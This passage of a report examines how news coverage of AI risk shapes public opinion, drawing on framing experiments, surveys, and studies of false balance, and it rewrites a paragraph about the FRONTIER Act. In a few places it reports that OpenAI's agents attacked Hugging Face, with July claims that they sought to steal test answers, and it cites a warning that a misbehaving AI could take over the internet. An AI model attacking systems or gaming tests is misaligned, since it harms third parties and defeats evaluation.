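People who hold the present-harms position often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, called this the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

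The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

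In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then worried that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of about this size would result if a quarter of readers gave an answer one step higher, say 3 instead of 2, and the rest answered as before. It could also result from fewer readers moving further, and nobody can tell which happened because each person saw only one version.

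The distraction hypothesis is about how extinction headlines affect the way people rate immediate harms. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated these harms after reading extinction headlines than after reading nothing.

| Question about immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
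| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one estimate in the table is negative, whereas most would be if extinction stories distracted people from AI's ordinary harms. That estimate, from May, fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. When they repeated the question in June with more people, the estimate was slightly positive. The only estimate that clearly remains significant after the correction is the 0.18 from February, which is also positive. People who had just read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing ordinary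 harm too.

In June, all four groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds about equally significant if they happened. This gives some support to Adelstein's claim that most people fear bias and job loss more than the dangers that worry the billionaires, although volunteers on a research website are not a representative sample of the public.

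The University of Zurich's public summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, claims slightly more than the data support. Participants rated capability, likelihood and significance, and someone may think extinction improbable but still find it the most alarming risk on the list. Gilardi's comment in the summary that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" is easier to defend.

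The experiments tested whether individuals become distracted, but the critics' complaint is also about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with one afternoon for AI can't devote it to both biological weapons and wrongful arrests, even if every member cares about both. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 was partly about this kind of tradeoff, so surveys of headline readers can't settle it.

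### Sentences and articles for and against AI

Other researchers have tested whether favourable or unfavourable coverage changes support for AI itself. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of reading only a sentence or two about AI. The experiment took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. One group read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI.

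On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for developing AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 after no sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The hopeful and frightening averages differed by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are), which researchers generally consider small. Neither sentence made a reliable difference compared with reading none. About 59 in 100 people supported developing AI after the hopeful sentence, and 55 in 100 did after the frightening one.

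Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, which had no clear effect alone but seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with pictures of the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Illustrating a story about AI risk with a Terminator may therefore strengthen the story's effect.

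A 2025 experiment in the same journal, *Science Communication*, used a much stronger treatment. In May 2024, the researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits, and others read one of similar length about its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and schools. On schools, the benefits article described lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write.

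Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the table compares the article readers with people who read only the definition.

| Question (1 to 7) | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, schools and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
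| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The researchers report the same two numbers, +0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error, so the figures for one of the two questions may be wrong.

The risks article had the larger effect throughout, and it also lowered trust in science's ability to solve problems. Reading about the dangers made people want more federal rules, a shift equivalent to 21 people in 100 moving up one step. Reading about the benefits made people like AI better but did not make them want fewer rules. If that holds outside the experiment, the acceleration side could persuade the public that AI will cure diseases without gaining any support for light regulation. The risks article was mostly about surveillance,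 errors and schools, so the result is better evidence about stories of present harms than about warnings of extinction.

These effects are larger than the ones from 2020, surely in part because a whole article is more persuasive than a sentence. But the researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. This cutoff didn't apply to the comparison group, which read only a definition, so hasty participants could stay in that group. This may partly explain why the comparison group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877. Because of the cutoff, the results describe people who read the article, while many readers of real news skim.

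For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany a news-style article that stressed either progress or risk and described AI in either human-like or machine-like terms. Readers trusted AI more after the progress version, and more still when the wording was machine-like. Another 868 people talked to a chatbot. There, the progress frame worked only indirectly, by making people less afraid, while human-like cues made the chatbot feel more like company. The researchers call the effects modest but systematic.

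German readers put more trust in AI when articles made it sound like a machine, perhaps because people tend to think of machines as precise and impartial. This complicates the suspicion that human-like language feeds hype. A reporter who replaces "the model decided" with "the model calculated" would be more accurate, but might lead some readers to trust the model's output more.

### Ten months of ordinary news

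In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people read. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, instead studied what people in the Netherlands thought while reading their usual news. They expected to find a moral panic about ChatGPT, a period when news and public alarm about a supposed threat feed each other, but did not find one.

Researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news organizations published between January and October 2023. Software classed each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and its results agreed well with those of a person who classed 100 of the sentences by hand. During the same months, the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, asking whether they had heard of ChatGPT and, if so, how large its effect on society would be and whether it would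 make society better or worse.

They then estimated how much coverage each person had seen. Suppose someone reads a newspaper's website five days a week, and in the four weeks before a survey the site ran 20 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of 0.1, on a scale from −1 (every sentence negative) to 1 (every sentence positive). That site adds 5 × 20 × 0.1 = 10 points to the reader's score. The researchers added up each person's points from every outlet they used and checked whether people with higher scores later had a better opinion of ChatGPT. They also took into account each person's opinion in the previous survey, because otherwise a newspaper whose readers already liked technology would seem to have persuaded them.

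The news taught people that ChatGPT existed. Awareness rose from 56 percent in January and February to 88 percent by the autumn. Among people who had not heard of it at one survey, the statistical model predicts that 45 percent of those with fairly low exposure and 54 percent of those with fairly high exposure would have learned of it by the next. But the tone of the coverage had no significant effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and people who read more strongly worded coverage did not expect it to have a larger impact. By far the best predictor of someone's opinion was the opinion they had held in the previous survey.

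Personal experience may have shaped opinions of AI more than the news did. *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet* (2024), a survey of 1,489 Dutch adults soon after ChatGPT's release, found that having used the chatbot was the main predictor of expecting good effects from it. Only one in ten had used it, and people who expect good effects are probably quicker to try it, so this does not prove that use changes minds. By early 2026, 67 percent of Americans told the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. News about everyday uses of AI may have less influence on people who can compare it with their own experience, but nobody can check a warning about extinction that way.

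### Why experiments and ordinary news disagree

The two sets of results are closer than they seem. The Dutch estimate for positive news is slightly above zero, and its margin of error allows for an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. The study could not reliably detect an effect of that size, which is not far below the 0.17 difference between the two opposing sentences of 2020. So the Dutch study is evidence against strong persuasion by newspapers, but it does not rule out weak persuasion.

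The exposure scores are also rough. Someone who opens a newspaper's website every day for the football results gets the same score as someone who reads every article about AI. Errors like this tend to make a real effect look smaller than it is. The researchers took people's news habits from a single earlier survey and did not analyse what television or social media reported. They suggest that future studies track which articles people open.

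A panel study can also miss an effect that reaches everyone at once. Dubèl and colleagues compared people who had seen different amounts and tones of coverage. If every Dutch newspaper had turned against ChatGPT in the same week and all readers had followed, the comparison would have shown little, because readers of different papers would still have had similar opinions. A large effect of this kind is unlikely here, since the tone of coverage stayed stable and opinion changed little. But this limitation would be a serious problem in a study of September 2026, when nearly every American outlet covered Amodei's essay within days.

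The experiments measure opinion minutes after reading, and none of those above checked whether the change lasted a month. They also usually show people one side, while ordinary readers see several. When Bingaman and colleagues gave people both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, average support was 2.55, between the averages for the two sentences alone, although the differences were too small to be reliable. Participants also can't skip the story, as someone bored by AI would at home, so the experiment measures an effect that the story might never have had.

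The experiments therefore give a better idea of how an article can affect someone who reads it attentively, while the Dutch study is a better guide to how a year's coverage affected a population. Neither is strong evidence that alarming coverage has turned Americans against AI. The experiments make it plausible that regularly reading worrying stories would lower support for AI, but nobody has shown that Americans read them regularly or that the effects accumulate.

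### The game frame, cynicism and the word "doomer"

Researchers tested the game frame on other political subjects long before AI became one. Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson described the best-known experiments in their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*. They gave people several days of news about a mayoral race in Philadelphia and the American debate over health care reform. Some versions stressed the politicians' strategies, and others stressed the problems and proposed solutions. People who received the strategy versions became more cynical about politics and more inclined to think politicians act only to win. Alon Zoizner pooled about thirty such studies in 2021 and found that strategic coverage makes people more cynical and leaves them knowing less about the substance of an issue.

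The cynicism that strategy coverage produces may not last. In a 2004 experiment, Claes de Vreese showed Dutch viewers a television report about the enlargement of the European Union. Those who saw a version about political strategy were more cynical right afterwards, but the difference had disappeared in a later survey. He concluded that the effect would persist only if people kept seeing such reports, as regular readers of political news do.

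Cynicism is sometimes justified. A voter in Oregon who learned that the AI industry had paid for an ad about drug companies had good reason to trust the next ad less. But readers may become as suspicious of the arguments about AI. Someone who has read only about a proxy war between companies could decide that Amodei's warnings and Schruers's complaints about conflicting state laws are both just tactics, and stop trying to work out which is right. A more straightforward harm is that readers learn less. Several of the stories about Alex Bores's defeat never explained the law that had made him a target.

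None of the AI experiments described above tested the game frame or the word "doomer". Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk, and the others varied how good or bad AI sounded. The experiments therefore don't show whether "doomer" makes readers dismiss a warning, take it more seriously or misunderstand it. The German finding that machine-like wording changed trust shows only that readers can react to word choice.

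An inexpensive experiment could test the label's effect. Researchers could write three versions of one accurate story about New York's RAISE Act, differing only in whether they call the law's backers "doomers", "AI safety advocates" or "supporters of the bill". They would ask readers whether they support the law, what they think its backers believe, and how much they trust those backers. The question about belief matters because people disagree about what "doomer" means. If the label had an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, each version would need about 540 readers for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To test the game frame at the same time, the story could open with the campaign money for half the readers in each group and with what the law requires for the other half.

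### Whether the public is as divided as the coverage implies

On the broadest question, whether the government has done enough to regulate AI, the public is less divided than reports of a fight between two camps can suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. In it, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little", as did 43 percent of the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive. That last result fits the experiment in which good news about AI did not reduce the demand for rules.

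Opinions about the people in charge of AI are more partisan. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported on the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, 2026 (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% |
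| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 (Pew) | 54% | 70% |
| The same, 2026 (Pew) | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 (Pew) | 59% | 60% |
| The same, 2026 (Pew) | 65% | 53% |
| Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year, 2026 (Axios Harris) | 35% | 44% |

Between the two Pew surveys, the party more doubtful of government on AI switched from Republicans under Biden to Democrats under Trump. People seem to have been judging the administration as much as its ability to regulate AI. Views of companies shifted in the same direction but by less, perhaps because Trump has made the industry's growth his own cause. According to the Washington Times, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans also rate Nvidia,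 Meta and X higher than Democrats do, by a growing margin.

Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Early in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The poll shows no sign that this raised its standing among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, though Anthropic was new to the ranking and has no earlier score for comparison.

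The Washington Times made the division sound deeper than its own figures allow when it wrote that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Thirty-five percent of Democrats told the same pollsters that their opinion of AI had become more positive, and a company cannot rank 15th in the country with a 1-point gap between the parties if Democrats dislike it. A reader who knew only the newspaper's claim would think Democrats had rejected the whole industry.

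The wording of polls can also create or hide a division. In a 2025 Pew survey that the Washington Times cited, 54 percent of Republicans had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI well. In February 2026, 61 percent had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate it effectively. Republicans may have lost faith within a year, or they may trust their country more than its government. A reporter who presented the two figures as a trend would be comparing answers to different questions.

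People can agree on regulation and still divide over companies because the regulation question is less specific. The answer "too little" doesn't specify a law, a sponsor or a cost, so the 65 percent probably includes people who want a ban on deepfakes, people who want tests before a model's release, and people who are angry about a data center near their home (49 percent opposed new ones in their area and 21 percent supported them). Questions about OpenAI or the federal government are about specific institutions, which many Americans associated with a party by 2026.

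A person can also want more regulation while doubting that the government can regulate effectively. In the two February surveys, which overlapped, 77 percent of Democrats held the first view and 74 percent held the second. Those figures add up to 151 percent, so if the samples are comparable, at least half of Democrats held both views. By the same reasoning, at least 14 percent of Republicans did. Holding both views is coherent, but it doesn't fit a story in which one side wants regulation and the other does not.

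Annenberg's survey also shows how quickly a party label divides respondents. The center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. Annenberg presented this 65-point gap as a sign of low polarization because it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The comparison is fair, but 65 points is still a very large gap between two parties whose members mostly agree that there is too little AI regulation.

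None of these surveys included a question about the dispute between the safety and acceleration positions, so they cannot show how many people hold either one. They also show little about preemption. In the Annenberg survey, 52 percent preferred the federal government to the states as the leader on AI regulation. A supporter of preemption might quote that figure, but the question did not cover whether Congress should cancel state laws or what should replace them. All three surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the calls for a slowdown in September.

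Elected officials also began with more agreement than recent coverage suggests. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI regulation in both parties, even when it was fairly strict. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted replied, and choosing laws that had passed made them more likely to see successful compromises. Still, their findings fit with the strong support from both parties for some of the nearly 150 AI bills that states considered between 2019 and 2022.

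Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

- how people define the problem, for example as discrimination or as competition with China
- which remedy they propose, since a study commission divides legislators less than a ban does
- who takes part, because professors are easier for both parties to accept than civil rights groups or technology executives
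- which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to, such as policing, insurance or schools

Early sponsors could choose a favourable policy area for their bills, a tactic the researchers call *subsystem shopping*. For example, a sponsor who wanted limits on an algorithm could present the bill as insurance regulation to avoid a fight over race and policing. This became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbying became better organized, and legislators moved from general principles to stronger rules.

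Reporters plausibly affect at least two of the four triggers by choosing which problem a story is about and whom to quote, although news coverage is not itself one of the four. Jacobson and colleagues cite earlier research finding that left-leaning outlets stressed the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning outlets stressed its security benefits. Nobody has shown that such coverage divided legislators or voters, and reporters could instead have been following politicians who had already split.

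Voters' views on AI do not always match what reporters might expect from their party. Jacobson and colleagues also cite a study in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to let police use AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, although they trusted the police less. Partisan cues had not yet settled everyone's view of AI, and a reporter who assumed they had would have misjudged the views of many of those Democrats.

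## Reporting a dispute in which experts disagree

Reporters who want to stay out of a partisan fight usually quote one person from each side. This works well when the question is about what people want, such as whether Congress or the states should take the lead on AI, but it can mislead readers when most experts agree on the answer. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in coverage of climate change, where experts agree unusually strongly. Some of their lessons apply to AI, but the AI dispute also includes questions that nobody can answer yet.

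### Climate coverage from 1988 to 2019

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. The study sampled about every sixth of the 3,543 news stories found in a database search, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet. By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that it was.

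| How the story treated human causes | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the view that humans contribute | 20 | 6% |
| Both views, stressing that humans contribute | 120 | 35% |
| Both views, with roughly equal attention | 179 | 53% |
| Both views, stressing doubt | 21 | 6% |

The study is famous for its 53 percent figure, which covers only stories about the causes of climate change. In 1988 and 1989 most stories reflected the scientists' view. Equal treatment became common from 1990, once politicians were fighting over the issue and a small group of sceptics had become regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research showing that government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources around then.

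"Balance as Bias," a 2004 study of US newspaper coverage of global warming, examined 367 stories about what to do and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures, or to voluntary and mandatory ones. It calls this biased because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. This argument is weaker than its objection to balanced coverage of whether humans cause warming. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between a law and a voluntary program also depends on costs and who should bear them, on which climate scientists have no special authority. Most political stories about AI are also about what to do.

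Balanced climate stories later became much rarer. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, took a random sample of 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 by 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 left after excluding those that took no view on the causes of climate change, 90 percent presented humans as a significant cause, about 6 percent gave human and natural causes equal weight, and about 4 percent denied or played down the human role. The method differed from the 2004 study's because it included letters and opinion pieces, but both samples included the New York Times and the Washington Post. In the later sample, only 7 percent of the Times's articles on causes and 4 percent of the Post's were balanced.

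Accuracy varied widely between newspapers. In Canada, the Toronto Star was accurate in 97 percent of articles and the conservative National Post in 71 percent. Two other conservative papers, Britain's Daily Mail and Australia's Daily Telegraph, were also near the bottom. Overall accuracy fell to 82 percent in 2010, after hackers published emails from climate researchers in Britain and sceptics presented them as a scandal. McAllister and colleagues point out that academics were still citing the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem. People were still complaining that the press balanced climate science with denial after the practice had mostly ended, so anyone who makes the same complaint about AI coverage should check when the stories were published.

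### What two quotations do to readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether telling readers exactly how few experts agree with a quoted dissenter is enough to prevent a false impression of expert opinion. He showed each of 402 Americans, recruited online, one of four statements that a real panel of economists had judged.

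| Statement | Economists who agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation and information technology are a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

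All participants saw the percentages. One group also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and Koehler told them he had deliberately chosen one from each side. Compared with people who saw only the percentages, this group thought the economists agreed less about the carbon tax and taxi fares, and they were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two divisive statements.

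Koehler had found a similar effect with film reviews. People who read the best and worst reviews of an unnamed film, along with a count of good and bad ones, were worse at telling widely praised films from mediocre ones. The effect was fairly small, but larger when Koehler had them rate each review first. Real readers probably pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a percentage, so news stories could have a larger effect than most of his experiments did. But films and taxi fares do not arouse the loyalties that climate change does, and he did not test people with strong opinions.

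In the economics experiment, people were more inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide policy when the supportive comment came first, so the order in which a reporter quotes experts can matter. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax thought climate change was so large a problem that neither policy would work, so he was not a climate sceptic. A reporter who quoted him as the other side would have made the same mistake as one who put Zoe Lofgren in Google's camp because both opposed SB 1047.

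The problem is worse when the second speaker lacks expertise. Maxwell Boykoff gave the example of a 2009 CNN segment called "Climate Change Battle" (University of Colorado Boulder, 2011). The host promised two of the best experts on climate change, but one guest was John Coleman, a founder of the Weather Channel. Viewers who trusted the introduction would have thought that climate experts were arguing with each other.

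### Telling readers where the evidence lies

Weight-of-evidence reporting is the usual remedy. As the communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody describes it, reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and report that along with the competing views, without having to decide who is right. The BBC has adopted the method, according to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, and NPR tells staff in its ethics handbook to acknowledge when the evidence weighs heavily on one side.

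Several experiments suggest that telling people the weight of the evidence helps. In three experiments on climate change, described in Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), the psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that contrarian claims made people think scientists agreed less. This happened even when the scientific view appeared beside the claims, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When people then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, this effect disappeared and their belief in climate change rose. Kohl, Kim and colleagues, in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, also found that the method can remove some of the doubt that lopsided disputes create.

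These results are consistent with Koehler's because the researchers asked different questions. Koehler found that opposing quotations still affect people who know the exact percentages, while Imundo and Rapp found that a statement of consensus makes up for a contrarian claim. A reporter who has to quote a fringe view should therefore add the consensus, but the quotation may still mislead readers, partly through repetition. In Australian National University's *'Fuel to the fire'*, researchers reported that climate-sceptic claims seemed truer to people the second time, even to those who were very concerned about climate change.

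How a report presents expert agreement also matters. Koehler cites research on the false claim that vaccines cause autism, in which figures on scientific agreement worked better with a photograph of one or more scientists. A vague phrase such as "one of the few who disagree" does not entirely remove the effect of false balance.

### Consensus messages and party loyalty

A *consensus message* tells people how many experts agree, for example that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on such messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of expert agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but moved their own beliefs toward the experts' view by only 0.12.

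Politics can weaken the message further. In the United States, conservatives tend to revise their estimates of scientific agreement less than other people do, and some people resent feeling that they are being told what to think. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the European Science-Media Hub in July 2026 that facts will not persuade people who see them as conflicting with their views. His warning is fair for polarised subjects, but the pooled experiments do not support giving up on facts, because the average message still moved people slightly towards the evidence.

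Scheufele advises telling people how scientists produce, test and revise findings, and not promising that any one finding is certain. This would have suited the reports about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Readers who had learned in July only that the agents stole test answers might have concluded that nobody knew anything when outside investigators gave a different motive in August. They would have been less surprised if they had also learned in July that OpenAI was relying on preliminary findings.

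### Sorting the claims about AI

Balanced coverage can mislead readers, depending on whether anyone can check the disputed claim. The table sorts some claims from the AI dispute, including several false ones, by what could settle them.

| Claim | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 would have jailed developers who failed to foresee a misuse | Document | The bill and the legal definition of perjury |
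| The FRONTIER Act would remove state protections for minors | Document | The text of the bill |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to steal test answers | Measurable | The agents' messages and written reasoning |
| Most Americans think the government regulates AI too much | Measurable | Representative surveys |
| Overriding state AI laws will save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 | Open forecast | Budget data after 2035, and the assumptions until then |
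| Advanced AI will cause human extinction | Open forecast | Nothing available now |

For the first two claims, the reporter should read the bill and say what it requires. Quoting a supporter and an opponent instead is an error even if both are eminent, because neither the senator who wrote a bill nor an investor who hates it gets to decide what its clauses say. When experts disagree about an unclear provision, as they did about whether the shutdown rule in SB 1047 covered open models, the reporter should quote the unclear words.

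For measurable claims, the reporter should say who measured what and how well. The evidence may still be incomplete, as it was for the Hugging Face attack. A careful story about that attack would call the outside investigators' account the best available, explain why, and not present OpenAI's July account as equally good. A reporter should also distinguish test results, such as what an AI system did in a simulation, from predictions based on them, such as what it would do in a power station.

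Many political claims combine a statement that can be checked with a forecast that cannot. "SB 1047 will kill open models" includes a claim about what the bill required and a forecast of how developers would respond. A reporter can correct the first part and attribute the second to the speaker. Amodei's warning that a misbehaving AI system could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is harder to test. He said only that it could happen, so an attack would prove him right, but a year without one would not prove him wrong.

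### Forecasts and false certainty

The lesson from climate coverage applies poorly to disputes over AI extinction risk and growth. The 97 percent agreement among climate scientists that reporters cite rests on decades of temperature records, ice cores and physics, whereas polls of AI researchers collect judgements about systems that nobody has built yet. The most respected AI researchers also disagree with each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismisses the danger. Quoting Bengio and LeCun side by side therefore doesn't create the false balance that comes from pairing a climate scientist with a television weatherman.

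A late-2023 follow-up to the survey behind the "half of AI researchers" claim found that about 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a majority of the pessimists gave at least 5 percent to an extremely good one. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

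Different kinds of experts also give different answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. Both projects predate the AI agents of 2026, and neither can show who is right.

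With such forecasts, false certainty is a bigger danger than false balance, and it can favour either side. Reporters treat the safety side's forecast as fact when they write that extinction is coming or that a safety bill will prevent it. They treat the opposite forecast as fact when they call the worry a "panic" or repeat Trump's word "hoax" without comment. Growth forecasts need the same care. The trade group's $600 billion figure might prove too high or too low, so a reporter should not present the savings as certain or dismiss them as fantasy.

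Two quotations can still distort an open question by leaving out the views between them. A story might quote someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects extinction unless governments step in, and then an investor who thinks the chance is zero, but most of the researchers surveyed fall between the two. Koehler suggests that a pair of opposing comments may lead people to divide all opinion into two halves. In his automation example, they would miss the 35 percent of economists who were uncertain. The closest evidence for AI comes from his divisive statements, where the two comments hardly changed how much agreement people perceived. But he did not test whether the comments led people to overlook the uncertain experts, and none of these experiments used a story about AI risk.

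Experiments on numbers in the news suggest that giving a range makes readers less sure of the figure, as it should, but only slightly reduces their trust in the source, which editors may worry about when admitting uncertainty. The range from the follow-up survey of AI researchers is clumsier than "half" but more accurate.

### Rewriting a paragraph about a bill

The following paragraph is invented, and so are its speakers, but the bill is real.

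> The FRONTIER Act has split the AI world. "This bill will save taxpayers $600 billion and keep America ahead of China," said a technology lobbyist. "It tears up every protection that states have given our children, and it could cost us our species," said an AI safety campaigner.

A weight-of-evidence version of the bill as introduced in July 2026 could read like this:

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would leave state protections for minors in place, although an AI safety campaigner said it "tears up" all of them. A technology lobbyist said the bill would save taxpayers $600 billion. That figure is a trade group's forecast of federal gains through 2035 from overriding state AI laws, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Researchers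 disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey did not cover whether state or federal rules would reduce that risk.

The new opening describes the law instead of a fight, because readers can't judge either speaker without knowing what the bill does. It also has to match the bill's current text. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, so a story written after that would need another sentence.

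The campaigner's claim about children now appears with a correction, because the bill's text shows it is wrong. Given the research on repeating false claims, it might be better to leave the claim out, unless the campaigner is prominent enough for the mistake to be news. The reporter could then ask for a sounder objection. One safety group thought an earlier draft of the bill did too little about advanced AI, a judgement readers can weigh against the bill's provisions.

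The revised passage keeps the $600 billion figure but adds who produced it and what it depends on. The bill overrides only some state laws, so the reporter should also ask the group how much of the saving would come from this bill. The revision omits the lobbyist's line about China because he gave no reason for it. If he had explained how state audits slow American companies more than their Chinese competitors, the argument would belong in the story.

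"It could cost us our species" doesn't indicate how likely that is, and a reader might take it as either a prediction or an exaggeration. The survey figures show that many researchers take the possibility seriously and many others think it unlikely. The last sentence separates the risk of extinction from the choice between federal and state law. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely might still prefer one strong federal law to fifty state laws, and someone who thinks it very unlikely might want states to keep their powers for other reasons.

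The rewritten paragraph is about three times as long as the original, and many stories don't have the room. A version of about the original length would keep the law and drop the forecasts:

> The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would keep state protections for minors. Supporters say companies need one national rulebook. Critics say the bill does too little about the most advanced AI.

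This version gives each side one sentence. That balance is fair here because readers already know what the bill does, and the remaining dispute is over how much regulation they want and who should provide it.

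## What makes a correction work

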